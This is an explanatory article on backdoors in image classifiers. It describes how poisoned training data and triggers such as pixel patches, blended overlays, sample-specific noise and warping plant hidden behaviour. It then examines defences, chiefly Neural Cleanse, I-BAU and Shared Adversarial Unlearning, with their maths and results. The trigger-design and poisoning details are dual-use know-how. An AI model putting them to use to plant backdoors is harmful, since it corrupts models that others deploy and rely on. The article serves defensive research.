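# Adversarial unlearning and parameter interpolation as defences against neural network backdoors

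## What is a backdoor, and what would it mean to remove one?

A backdoor in a neural network is behaviour that an attacker hides in the network during training and that appears only when an input carries a trigger, which is a pattern or change the attacker chooses. The network behaves normally on all other inputs, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. The attacker usually wants the classifier to give every picture with the trigger the same label, called the target class. For example, a street-sign classifier might read ordinary stop signs correctly but label a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it as a speed limit sign.

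Researchers have proposed dozens of defences. Some filter the training data or inspect each input to a deployed model, while others repair the network after training. Adversarial unlearning and parameter interpolation are two approaches to repair. Adversarial unlearning searches for input changes that mislead the model, then trains the model to resist them. Parameter interpolation forms a new model from a weighted combination of other models' weights. Both address the same problem, and researchers judge them by the same few measures.

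### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted their first backdoors in a network that classifies handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the bottom right corner of the image, which they had checked was dark in every ordinary image. They added the trigger to copies of a random share of the training images and gave the copies labels of their choice, for example labelling a 1 as a 5. They then added these copies to the training set and trained a standard network on it.

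The first experiment tested a single-pixel trigger on all 90 pairs of true digit and false digit. The backdoored networks misread ordinary digits at most 0.17 percentage points more often than an honestly trained network with 99.5% accuracy, and sometimes slightly less often. They failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered digits. In a second experiment, with US traffic signs and a trigger the size of a sticky note, the networks misclassified more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs.

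The way networks learn makes this combination possible. A network computes its answer from the input x and a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights, written together as θ. For each training image it gives every class a probability, and a loss function turns those probabilities into a penalty. Image classifiers mostly use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label in the training data. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Training looks for the θ that makes the average penalty over all n training images small:

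minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ loss(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here f_θ(x_i) is the network's output for image i and y_i is the label that came with it. The search uses gradient descent. The gradient has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. The training program computes the gradient on a small random batch of images, moves all the weights a short step in the opposite direction, and repeats.

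This procedure treats the attacker's labels the same as genuine ones. The poisoned set trains the network on two tasks, reading digits and giving the attacker's label when the corner pixel is bright. Because that pixel is never bright in ordinary images, the network can do well on one task without getting much worse at the other. Gu and colleagues found some of the network components involved in the second task. In the digit network, certain first-layer filters had specialised in detecting the trigger. In the traffic-sign network, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present.

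Networks usually learn the link between trigger and target class easily. In *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark that runs many attacks against many defences under common conditions, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that the loss mostly fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. Poisoned images all push the weights towards the same class, so their gradients are more similar to one another than those of clean images. The corner patch was an exception. The network eventually learned it well, but more slowly than the clean images, perhaps because the random crops and flips of normal training disturb such a small mark.

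### Other triggers

Studies differ in how much power they assume the attacker has. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes data poisoning, where the attacker can only alter the training data, from outsourced training, where the attacker runs the whole training process and hands over the finished weights. The second case is not unusual. The paper cites an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants used third-party weights.

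In later tests, the name BadNets usually refers to a small fixed patch, such as a white 3 × 3 pixel square in one corner of a colour photograph. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) used a faint overlay instead. Its blended attack mixes a whole second image k, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon, into the picture x as αk + (1 − α)x. The attacker can keep α small in the training data, where someone might inspect the images, and raise it when using the backdoor. In a face-recognition training set of around 600,000 images, 115 poisoned ones were enough for the attack to work more than 80% of the time.

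A patch or an overlay is the same for every image, which gives the defender a fixed pattern to search for. Two attacks avoid this by using sample-specific triggers, which differ from image to image. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents SSBA, in which an encoder network hides a short string in each image as invisible noise. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) introduces the Input-Aware attack, in which a generator network produces a separate pattern for each image. Its training data also include images that carry another image's pattern but keep their own correct label, so the backdoored network learns to ignore a trigger on the wrong image.

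WaNet (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the whole image slightly along a fixed, smooth warping field instead of adding anything to it. The warp is the same for every image, but the resulting change in pixel values depends on the image. In Nguyen and Tran's test, people asked to tell warped images from clean ones were wrong 28% of the time, compared with less than 8% for the older triggers tested.

In most of these attacks the poisoned training images carry wrong labels, which a person checking the data could notice. Clean-label poisoning avoids this by putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) showed that adding the trigger alone fails, because the network can recognise a bird from its ordinary features and so learns little from the trigger. Turner and colleagues therefore made the images harder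 to recognise before adding it. One of their methods holds the weights of a separate network fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, and changes the pixels within a small limit to increase the loss. A person still sees a bird in the altered image, but the network no longer recognises it. Such images are called adversarial examples, and adversarial unlearning relies on the same search. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) ranks clean-label poisons among the most troublesome threats because simple label checks do not catch them.

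### What the defender has to work with

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, describe the usual setting for repairing a backdoored model. The defender has full access to the model's weights and a small clean set of trustworthy, correctly labelled images. The defender doesn't know the trigger or the target class and has no examples containing the trigger. In their tests, the clean set is 5% of the original training data, which is 2,500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

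A set of 2,500 images is too small for the obvious remedy of discarding the model and training a new one. Training can also take weeks on many processors, as Gu and colleagues point out, which is why people get their models from outsiders.

Each possible setting of a network's d weights is a point in a d-dimensional weight space. The loss gives each point a height, and training moves the network downhill. The attacker delivers a point where the loss is low both on clean images with their true labels and on triggered images with the attacker's label. The defender wants a point where the clean loss is still low but the triggered loss is high, but can measure only the clean loss, which may be exactly the same for a backdoored model and a sound one.

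### Fine-tuning and pruning

The simplest repair is fine-tuning, in which the defender continues gradient descent from the delivered weights using only the clean set. The model's loss on clean data is already near its minimum, so the gradient is small, the weights hardly move, and the backdoor can survive. Wu and colleagues saw signs of this with a clean-label attack. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, the backdoored model classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly before any fine-tuning, and fine-tuning changed the activity of its neurons little. When 10% was poisoned, the model initially classified 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed the neurons' activity much more and weakened the backdoor considerably. Poisoning more of the data can therefore make a backdoor easier to remove, which is one reason to distrust results from a single poisoning rate.

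Backdoors can also survive training on a new task. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of their US traffic-sign network to recognise Swedish signs, leaving the earlier layers unchanged. The new network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly, but only 61.6% of signs with the old trigger.

Pruning relies on the finding that some neurons are used only by the backdoor. The defender runs the clean set through the network and removes the neurons that stay dormant. Fine-pruning, the usual pruning baseline, then fine-tunes the remaining network. Li and colleagues argued that this approach should work only for simple triggers that a few independent neurons can encode, and that it would fail against sample-specific triggers.

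The evidence is mixed. Wei and colleagues ran fine-pruning on CIFAR-10 models and measured how often the trigger still worked. For SSBA, the rate fell only from 98% to 84%, as Li and colleagues would expect. But fine-pruning almost eliminated the Input-Aware trigger (98% to 0.04%) and WaNet (90% to 1%), while the blended attack, which uses a plain overlay, stayed at 99%. The BadNets patch fell only to 57%. Nguyen and Tran had earlier found pruning useless against Input-Aware, but they describe only cutting neurons, so the fine-tuning step may explain the difference. Both baselines are unreliable, but a new method can't be assumed to beat either one.

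### Measuring a repair

The figures just given are attack success rates. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class, leaving out images that belong to that class anyway. With T for the operation that adds the trigger, Turner and colleagues write it as

ASR = Pr[ f_θ(T(x)) = target class | true class ≠ target class ]

Attack success rate (ASR) excludes images from the target class, because a correct answer on one of them would otherwise count as a success for the attacker. Clean accuracy is accuracy on images without a trigger. Recovered accuracy, which many papers call robust accuracy, is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class. ASR and recovered accuracy add up to at most 100%, and any remainder is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to a class that is neither the true one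 nor the target.

To compare defences with one number, researchers often use the defence effectiveness rate:

DER = [max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2

If a repair lowers clean accuracy from 93% to 91% and ASR from 100% to 6%, the drops are 0.02 and 0.94, so DER = (0.94 − 0.02 + 1) / 2 = 0.96.

A defence that changes nothing has a DER of 0.5. A defence that made the same ten-class model give every image the same non-target label would reduce ASR to zero and accuracy to about 10%, but would still score 0.59. DER also ignores any recovered accuracy, which can matter a great deal. Wei and colleagues tested several defences against WaNet on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes. These included fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger for each class and then suppresses its effect.

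| WaNet on Tiny ImageNet | Clean accuracy | ASR | Recovered accuracy | DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 56.8% | 99.5% | 0.4% | – |
| Fine-pruning | 53.8% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 0.963 |
| Neural Cleanse | 53.3% | 0.2% | 51.6% | 0.979 |

The two repairs have nearly equal DER scores. After Neural Cleanse, the model classified triggered images about as accurately as clean ones. After fine-pruning, it still got almost every triggered image wrong, though no longer in the way the attacker had planned. Wu and colleagues found that this shortfall in recovered accuracy grows with the number of classes, and they added a second score that uses the gain in recovered accuracy instead of the fall in ASR.

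"Removing" a backdoor can mean that the known trigger stops working, which a low attack success rate (ASR) is enough to show. It can also mean that the model classifies triggered inputs correctly again, as a driver would need it to do with a doctored stop sign, and recovered accuracy measures this. A stricter definition requires that nothing remain in the weights that an attacker could use to revive the backdoor. Neither ASR nor recovered accuracy tests for this, and *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) found dormant backdoors in models whose ASR was close to zero.

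## How does training on adversarially found triggers remove a backdoor?

Clean images provide only a weak signal for fine-tuning. A defender who knew the trigger could get a much stronger signal by adding it to the clean images and training on them with their true labels, since the model misclassifies nearly all triggered images. Adversarial unlearning does this with a substitute for the trigger.

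### Reconstructing a trigger for each class

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, started from a simple property of backdoors. A small trigger moves images of any class into the target class, while moving every image into some other class usually takes a much larger change. For each class in turn, they therefore looked for the smallest patch that would send all clean images there. The patch has a pattern Δ and a mask m, which gives each pixel a value between 0 (keep the original) and 1 (replace it with the pattern):

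x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For a candidate class t, gradient descent then chooses m and Δ to minimise

average loss(f_θ(x′), t) + λ · |m|

The first term is small when the model puts the patched images in class t. The second term adds up the values in the mask, so it penalises large patches. The program adjusts λ during the search so that the patch works on more than 99% of the clean images. Once every class has a patch, an outlier test compares the patch sizes and flags any class whose patch is unusually small.

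To remove the backdoor, Wang and colleagues took a 10% sample of the original training images, added the reconstructed patch to a fifth of them without changing the labels, and trained the model on this sample for one pass. In a classifier for GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes, this reduced ASR from 97.4% to 0.14% and clean accuracy from 96.5% to 92.9%. Training with the attacker's real trigger did no better (0.19%), and the same training without any patch left ASR at 95.7%.

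The reconstructed trigger doesn't need to look like the real one. One face-recognition model had a Trojan backdoor, in which the attacker optimises the trigger to activate particular neurons. The reconstructed trigger appeared in a different part of the image and was less than a tenth of the real trigger's size, yet training on it cut the attack success rate from 99.9% to 3.7%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because training the same model on clean images alone cut the rate to 10.9%.

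The outlier test becomes unreliable when the attacker targets many classes, because a small patch stands out only if most classes are clean. On GTSRB, detection became very difficult once more than eight classes had their own trigger. The reconstruction still worked, so a cautious defender can skip the test and unlearn the patches for every class. When Wang and colleagues did this for all 43 classes, average ASR fell to 2.83%.

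An all-to-all attack, in which a single trigger makes the model classify images of each class i as class i + 1, causes a deeper problem. Each class is a target only for images from one other class, so a defender who searches for a patch that sends all images to class t is looking for something the attacker never planted. For backdoors that affect only some source classes, Wang and colleagues proposed searching every pair of source and target classes, but they tried this on only one pair of handwritten digits. It multiplies the computation by the number of classes, and searching by target class alone already took 5.2 hours for a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes.

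### One perturbation for every image

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, did away with the loop over classes. Their method, I-BAU (implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning), looks for the solution of a minimax problem:

minimise over θ: the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of H(δ, θ)

where H(δ, θ) = (1/n) Σ loss(f_θ(x_i + δ), y_i)

δ is a single change that the method adds to all n clean images, and ‖δ‖ is its length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The inner problem is to find the δ of length at most C that maximizes the average loss on the correct labels. The outer problem is to find weights that keep this worst-case loss low. Because δ only has to make the model misclassify images, the defender doesn't have to guess the target class, and the backdoor can have more than one. Zeng and colleagues treat Neural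 Cleanse as a special case that solves the two problems separately, first reconstructing triggers and then training on them.

Ordinary adversarial training, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) put in minimax form, gives each image its own perturbation:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ [the maximum over ‖δ_i‖ ≤ C of loss(f_θ(x_i + δ_i), y_i)]

The maximum is now inside the sum, so each δ_i can be tailored to one picture. A universal perturbation has to work on many pictures at once, as a patch or overlay trigger does.

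Resisting one shared perturbation is also easier for a model than resisting a different one for each image. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) had already used the same minimax to train networks from scratch, with no backdoor involved. On CIFAR-10, normal training gave 95.2% clean accuracy, training against a shared perturbation gave 93.5%, and training against per-image perturbations gave 87.3%. Universal perturbations reduced the three networks' accuracy to 9.2%, 91.8% and 86.1%, respectively.

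The network in the 9.2% result had no backdoor, yet one shared change still made it fail on almost everything. A search for the worst δ can therefore find a natural weakness of the network instead of the attacker's trigger.

### Why simple alternation was erratic

The obvious way to solve the minimax problem is to alternate between finding δ with the weights fixed and taking a gradient step on the weights with δ fixed. Zeng and colleagues tried this on a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets backdoor, using an off-the-shelf algorithm for universal perturbations. Over 20 runs, ASR varied widely between runs, and within a run it fell slowly and unevenly. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, also blame unstable training for the accuracy that models often lose in naive adversarial training.

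Zeng and colleagues partly blame the off-the-shelf algorithm. It goes through the images one at a time, and whenever the current δ fails to make the model misclassify an image, it finds the smallest extra change that does and adds it to δ. Changes for different images can cancel each other out. Shafahi and colleagues also point out that the procedure is not guaranteed to converge.

Their more general objection is to how alternation updates the weights. The update relies on Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient of the worst-case loss is the gradient of the loss at the worst δ, with that δ held constant. This requires the exact worst δ, which a search of a few steps won't reach. Zeng and colleagues add that the theorem holds only for convex losses, but this argument is weaker, because *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* applies a version that needs only a loss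 with continuous derivatives in the weights.

The method can still work when the search is inexact. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem doesn't strictly apply to such a search, but reports that ordinary adversarial training works well in practice. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a further risk, for language classifiers, of relying on a single worst case. A step that makes the model less sensitive to one adversarial example can make it more sensitive to others, so the worst-case loss may rise.

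### The implicit hypergradient

I-BAU still alternates, but it changes the step on the weights. Let δ(θ) be the perturbation that the unfinished search returns when the weights are θ. The loss to reduce is H(δ(θ), θ), which depends on θ in two ways. The chain rule gives

hypergradient = ∂H/∂θ + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ · ∂H/∂δ

The direct term, ∂H/∂θ, measures how the loss changes with the weights when δ is held fixed. The indirect term, which simple alternation leaves out, measures how the loss changes because the search would find a different δ for the new weights.

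Standard software computes ∂H/∂θ and ∂H/∂δ easily. The difficult part is dδ/dθ, the rate at which the search result changes with the weights. Suppose that the search had finished at a peak, where ∂H/∂δ = 0. If the weights change slightly and δ moves to the new peak, this slope must remain zero, so

(∂²H/∂δ²) · dδ/dθ + ∂²H/∂δ∂θ = 0

and therefore

dδ/dθ = −(∂²H/∂δ²)⁻¹ · ∂²H/∂δ∂θ

This is an application of the implicit function theorem, which gives the implicit hypergradient its name. Zeng and colleagues also use the formula at the unfinished δ, where it is only approximate. They justify this by analogy with optimisation methods that use second derivatives, which are known to tolerate errors in those derivatives.

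A toy loss, H = θδ − δ²/2, shows the effect with one weight, θ = 1, and one pixel, δ. The loss is highest at δ = θ, where it equals θ²/2, so the true gradient of the worst-case loss is θ, or 1. Suppose the search stops halfway, at δ = 0.5.

- The direct gradient is ∂H/∂θ = δ = 0.5, only half the true value.
- The remaining slope is ∂H/∂δ = θ − δ = 0.5.
- The second derivatives are ∂²H/∂δ² = −1 and ∂²H/∂δ∂θ = 1, so dδ/dθ = 1.
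- The correction is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the sum is 1.

The match is exact because this loss is quadratic, and it would be approximate for a real network. The algorithm listing in the first version of the paper gives the correction a plus sign where the derivation has a minus, which would make the sum 0 in this example.

The correction matters only because the search stops before it reaches δ = 1. At δ = 1 the remaining slope would be zero, so the correction would vanish and the direct gradient alone would be right, as Danskin's theorem implies.

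The formula suits a limit C large enough for the peak to lie inside it. If C were 0.5 in the example, δ = 0.5 would already be the exact optimum, because the search could go no further. The worst-case loss would then be θ/2 − 1/8, with a gradient of 0.5. The direct term alone gives this gradient, and the correction would wrongly double it.

### The algorithm

I-BAU starts from the backdoored weights and repeats four steps.

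1. Set δ to zero.
2. Compute the gradient of H with respect to δ on the clean images and move δ a short way along it. If δ is now longer than C, shrink it to length C. Do this T times.
3. Compute the implicit hypergradient at the resulting δ.
4. Move the weights a short way in the opposite direction.

The third step involves ∂²H/∂δ², a matrix with more than nine million entries for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values. To save computation, I-BAU never builds or inverts this matrix. It treats the calculation as a system of linear equations and approximates the solution with an iterative solver, which ran for five iterations in the experiments. For most attacks with a single target class, one round of the whole procedure was enough.

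Zeng and colleagues set C, the limit on the trigger's length, to 10 in their main tests. They also tried several limits on a GTSRB model whose watermark trigger had a length of about 8.7. Limits above that length worked well, and raising the limit further reduced accuracy only slightly. They recommend a large C because a defender doesn't know how long the trigger is.

### What the theorems cover

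Zeng and colleagues' convergence theorem bounds the error in the hypergradient. The error shrinks as the inner search takes more steps, provided that the loss has sufficiently smooth derivatives and is strongly convex in δ. "Convex" appears to be a slip for "concave", because the proof requires gradient ascent to settle at a single point. This happens when the loss curves downwards in every direction, as the toy loss does. On a strongly convex loss, gradient ascent would move away from any such point.

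Deep networks don't satisfy the condition in either form. Their loss is neither convex nor concave in the pixels, and a search can end at different local peaks. Even where the theorem holds, it concerns only the accuracy of each step and doesn't guarantee that the steps remove the backdoor.

Two further theorems address whether resistance learned on the clean set carries over to new images. For a linear classifier, with probability at least 1 − ξ, the error rate on new images with δ added is at most

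error on the clean set + 2C_θ(χ + C)/√n + 3√(ln(1/ξ)/(2n))

In the first term, an image counts as an error unless the model classifies it correctly by a set margin. C_θ limits the size of the weights, and χ limits the size of an image. The other two terms shrink as the number of clean images n grows. The matching bound for per-image perturbations has an extra factor of √d in the middle term, where d is the number of pixel values. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55. This supports the idea that a small clean set can train a model to resist one shared perturbation, but the proof covers only linear models.

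The theorem for neural networks requires activation functions with bounded slopes and weight matrices of bounded size, and ordinary networks meet both conditions. However, the bound multiplies together the sizes of all the weight matrices, which can easily push it above 100%, where it guarantees nothing. Zeng and colleagues write that the bound improves as the number of clean images, n, grows. But in the formula as printed, the terms for the data and for the first layer each grow with √n, so together they cancel the n in the denominator.

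They repaired a larger network, ResNet-18, using clean sets of different sizes. They then added the real trigger to the images used for the repair and to new images, and compared the network's error on the two groups. The gap was 1.67 percentage points with 500 clean images and 0.35 points with 5,000.

### How I-BAU did in its authors' tests

Most of the experiments used a simplified VGG, a small image classifier with six convolutional layers. Zeng and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB with 20% of the training images poisoned. They gave each repair method 5,000 clean images from the test set and evaluated it on the rest. They tried eleven attacks, seven with fixed patterns in the main tests and four of other kinds in an appendix. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 clean accuracy and ASR results, with the average ASR in the last row.

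| Attack (clean accuracy / ASR, %) | No defence | Neural Cleanse | Fine-pruning | I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 84.9 / 98.3 | 83.4 / 8.8 | 82.2 / 96.7 | 83.4 / 12.3 |
| Blended overlay | 84.8 / 99.8 | 83.1 / 34.0 | 81.2 / 89.8 | 82.3 / 13.0 |
| Trojan watermark | 84.9 / 100.0 | 81.8 / 6.0 | 81.6 / 99.9 | 83.6 / 3.4 |
| Smooth trigger | 85.3 / 99.2 | 83.7 / 46.9 | 82.7 / 9.4 | 83.5 / 18.3 |
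| All-to-all | 86.4 / 85.0 | 85.4 / 82.9 | 84.5 / 66.5 | 80.3 / 10.5 |
| Seven triggers, seven targets | 86.0 / 98.4 | No trigger found | 83.4 / 73.2 | 77.4 / 13.0 |

I-BAU's advantage is consistency. Neural Cleanse did slightly better on the BadNets patch, but it left a third of the blended attacks working and nearly half of those with the smooth trigger, a pattern designed to be hard to spot in an image's frequency spectrum. I-BAU also did worst on the smooth trigger, leaving an ASR of 18.3%, just below the paper's 20% threshold for a failed defence. Fine-pruning did best on this trigger, though it failed against the other six fixed patterns.

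Neural Cleanse was useless against attacks with many targets, while I-BAU reduced ASR to 10.5% in the all-to-all case and to an average of 13.0% with seven triggers. Accuracy fell by 6.0 and 8.5 points respectively, and the seven-trigger repair needed more than 200 rounds. Neural Attention Distillation, which fine-tunes one copy of the model and uses it to guide the repair of another, did about as well against the seven triggers (77.4% accuracy and 10.9% ASR), but it reduced accuracy on GTSRB to 10.8%. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to its default random flipping of images, which changes what a traffic sign means.

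I-BAU did better on GTSRB. After 100 rounds, ASR was at most 5.1% for any single trigger pattern and 0.04% in the all-to-all case. With seven triggers, it averaged 4.2%. Accuracy rose slightly in all these cases because the 5,000 clean images also served as extra training data.

For CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues recorded I-BAU's result at the point where its accuracy had dropped to about the level of the most effective competing method. This allows a fair comparison of ASR at equal accuracy, but a defender couldn't choose that stopping point, because identifying the most effective method requires the trigger. The single-trigger GTSRB results are closer to what a defender would get because they used a fixed number of rounds.

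The running times have a similar limitation, because they measure how long each defence took to bring ASR below 20%, and a defender can't see when that happens and so wouldn't know when to stop. I-BAU took 6.8 seconds on average on CIFAR-10 and 7.8 seconds on GTSRB. Fine-pruning took 45 and 84 seconds, and Neural Cleanse, which has to search every class, took 385 and 1,865. These times are still a good guide to the defences' relative speed.

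I-BAU was also much steadier than simple alternation. In the same BadNets setting, a single round disabled the backdoor, and ASR fell more smoothly within each run. It is unclear how much of this is due to the hypergradient, because I-BAU also replaces the off-the-shelf perturbation algorithm with gradient ascent on the average loss. Shafahi and colleagues had made alternation work without any correction by taking one step on δ and one on the weights for each batch, and carrying δ over to the next. They were training new networks, so their result may not apply to repairing backdoored ones, but it suggests that the search algorithm may account for much of the improvement.

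Zeng and colleagues tested smaller clean sets on a CIFAR-10 model with the Trojan watermark. Before repair, the model had 84.9% accuracy and a 99.96% attack success rate.

| Clean images | Accuracy after I-BAU | ASR after I-BAU |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 82.2% | 7.0% |
| 500 | 80.1% | 5.2% |
| 100 | 76.9% | 4.0% |

With 100 images, Neural Cleanse left the attack success rate at 99.9%, so I-BAU's result is impressive even though it lowered accuracy by eight points. But Zeng and colleagues noticed elsewhere that I-BAU finds the two Trojan triggers more easily than others, probably because the attacker had optimised them, so 100 images may not be enough for the smooth trigger.

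The four attacks in the appendix don't fit the formula x + δ. One replaces the whole image with a picture of Hello Kitty, and I-BAU stopped it within three rounds. Another, the hidden-trigger attack, poisons the training set with images that carry optimised noise instead of the visible trigger. It was too weak at its original settings, so Zeng and colleagues strengthened it until its ASR reached 89%. I-BAU then reduced this to 11.1% in 20 rounds and 0.2% in 90. I-BAU also reduced the ASR of the warping attack WaNet from 99.6% to 10.8%, while accuracy fell from 94.4% to 92.9%.

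The step size in these repairs was 0.1 for the Hello Kitty attack and 0.0001 for WaNet, while the example run in the official code, reds-lab's *I-BAU*, uses 0.001. A defender without the trigger would struggle to choose between values so far apart.

Surprisingly, I-BAU reduced ASR from 99.2% to 9.6% against the Input-Aware attack, even though that attack gives every image its own pattern, so no single δ can match the trigger. Accuracy fell by less than one point. Zeng and colleagues have no theory of why a shared perturbation was enough.

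## Which adversarial examples should the model unlearn?

I-BAU's success against the Input-Aware attack didn't always hold in other tests. When Wei and colleagues ran it against that attack on CIFAR-10 in their own setup, the attack success rate was still 63%.

Ordinary adversarial training gives each clean image its own perturbation, so the search can also find sample-specific triggers. However, most of the adversarial examples it finds are unrelated to the backdoor.

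### The cost of unlearning everything

A defender who doesn't know the trigger's size has to search a wide range of image changes, many of which exploit the model's natural weaknesses. Wei and colleagues let each pixel change by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, far more than researchers normally allow in studies of adversarial robustness. Changes this large can make a model misclassify almost any image, and fine-tuning on a small clean set can't teach the model to resist them all.

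Wei and colleagues show this with a Tiny ImageNet model that had a blended backdoor. They fine-tuned it with ordinary adversarial training for 100 passes over the clean set. At the point they marked, the search could mislead the model on more than 96% of images, while the trigger worked on fewer than 4% (the ASR), a gap of 96.4 percentage points. Nearly all of the remaining training effort went into weaknesses the attacker had never planted. Clean accuracy fell considerably during training, and ASR fluctuated instead of falling steadily.

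### Examples that mislead both models

The defender has a resource that ordinary adversarial training ignores, which is the backdoored model itself. Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU), the method that Wei and colleagues propose, keeps a frozen copy of it for comparison. Suppose that the model under repair misclassifies a perturbed image. There are three possibilities:

- The backdoored model gives the same wrong answer. Wei and colleagues call this a shared adversarial example.
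- The backdoored model classifies the image correctly.
- The backdoored model also gets the image wrong, but chooses a different wrong class.

If a trigger worked on an image before the repair and still works after it, the backdoored and purified models both put the triggered image in the target class. They give the same wrong answer, so the triggered image is a shared adversarial example. A perturbed image on which the models disagree can't be a surviving trigger, so unlearning it does nothing directly against the backdoor.

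Not every shared adversarial example is related to the trigger. The model under repair starts as a copy of the backdoored one and inherits its natural weaknesses along with the backdoor, so many shared examples will exploit those weaknesses instead. Comparing the two models therefore rules out only some of the examples unrelated to the trigger.

### A bound on the attack success rate

Wei and colleagues turn this argument into a bound. Let D be the clean images that don't belong to the target class, and let S be the set of perturbations that the search may use. The bound compares three quantities, each measured on D:

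- The backdoor risk, R_bd, is the purified model's ASR.
- The adversarial risk, R_adv, is the share of images that the purified model misclassifies under at least one perturbation in S.
- The sub-adversarial risk, R_sub, counts only shared adversarial examples for images on which the trigger worked before the repair. For the other images, it counts every adversarial example, because a repair could make the trigger start working on them.

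The theory needs one assumption. For every clean image x, the change that the trigger makes, T(x) − x, must lie in S. The trigger is then one of the perturbations that the search could try, and

R_bd ≤ R_sub ≤ R_adv

The first inequality holds because a surviving trigger is always a shared adversarial example. The second holds because R_sub leaves out some failures that R_adv includes. The argument does not require the trigger to be the same for every image, and Wei and colleagues extend it to several triggers and target classes.

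A defender can't calculate R_sub, since it depends on the target class and on which images the trigger worked on. SAU therefore uses the share of all clean images that have a shared adversarial example, R_share. This is no longer strictly an upper bound. Leaving out the images on which the trigger originally failed can hide a risk of up to 1 minus the original ASR, and adding images from the target class dilutes the average. For ten equally common classes, the two error terms in the paper combine to give

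R_bd ≤ (1 − original ASR) + R_share / 0.9

If the original ASR was 98%, the first term adds only 0.02. The search leaves a bigger practical gap, because R_share refers to the worst perturbation anywhere in S, and a search of a few steps can miss it. Failing to find shared adversarial examples therefore doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone.

### The two-level objective

SAU has an inner search for shared adversarial examples and an outer step that unlearns them. Write θ for the weights under repair, θ_bd for the frozen backdoored weights, and x̃_i = x_i + ε_i for a perturbed image. The outer problem is

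minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ [λ₁ · L_clean(x_i, y_i) + λ₂ · L_unlearn(x̃_i, y_i)]

where each ε_i is the perturbation in S that maximises

λ₃ · L_fool(x̃_i, y_i) + λ₄ · L_agree(x̃_i)

The four terms are as follows.

- L_clean is the cross-entropy on the unaltered image, which preserves clean accuracy.
- L_fool is the average of the two models' cross-entropies on the perturbed image with its true label. Raising it pushes both models towards a wrong answer.
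- L_agree is minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' class probabilities. This divergence is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ, so raising L_agree pushes the models towards the same answer.
- L_unlearn is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model under repair gives to the backdoored model's answer. If the backdoored model's answer is correct, L_unlearn is zero.

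For example, if the backdoored model classifies a perturbed cat as a truck and the model under repair gives "truck" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 2.3. If that probability falls to 0.1, the penalty is 0.1. L_unlearn doesn't require the answer "cat", because "dog" would reduce the penalty just as well.

Before the first update, the two models are identical and agree on every image, so L_agree is constant and only L_fool affects the search. The search becomes selective only after the models start to differ.

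In their experiments, Wei and colleagues set λ₁, λ₂ and λ₄ to 1 and λ₃ to 0.01. For each batch of clean images, the program takes five search steps. Each step moves every pixel by 0.2 in the direction that raises the inner objective, then cuts any total change larger than 0.2 back to 0.2. The program then updates the weights once, holding the perturbations fixed. It simply alternates between the search and the update, without I-BAU's correction. They ran it for 100 passes over the clean set on CIFAR-10 and 20 on Tiny ImageNet.

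### What SAU achieved

The main tests used PreAct-ResNet18, a common medium-sized image classifier, with 10% of the training images poisoned and a clean set of 5%. The table gives ASR and recovered accuracy after repair. SIG is a clean-label attack that adds a wave pattern to images of the target class. Wei and colleagues could run it only on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate.

| Attack (ASR / recovered accuracy, %) | I-BAU, CIFAR-10 | SAU, CIFAR-10 | I-BAU, Tiny ImageNet | SAU, Tiny ImageNet |
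|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 1.2 / 88.9 | 1.5 / 88.8 | 98.3 / 1.6 | 0.5 / 51.2 |
| Blended overlay | 14.0 / 53.2 | 6.1 / 64.9 | 93.0 / 4.2 | 0.1 / 25.3 |
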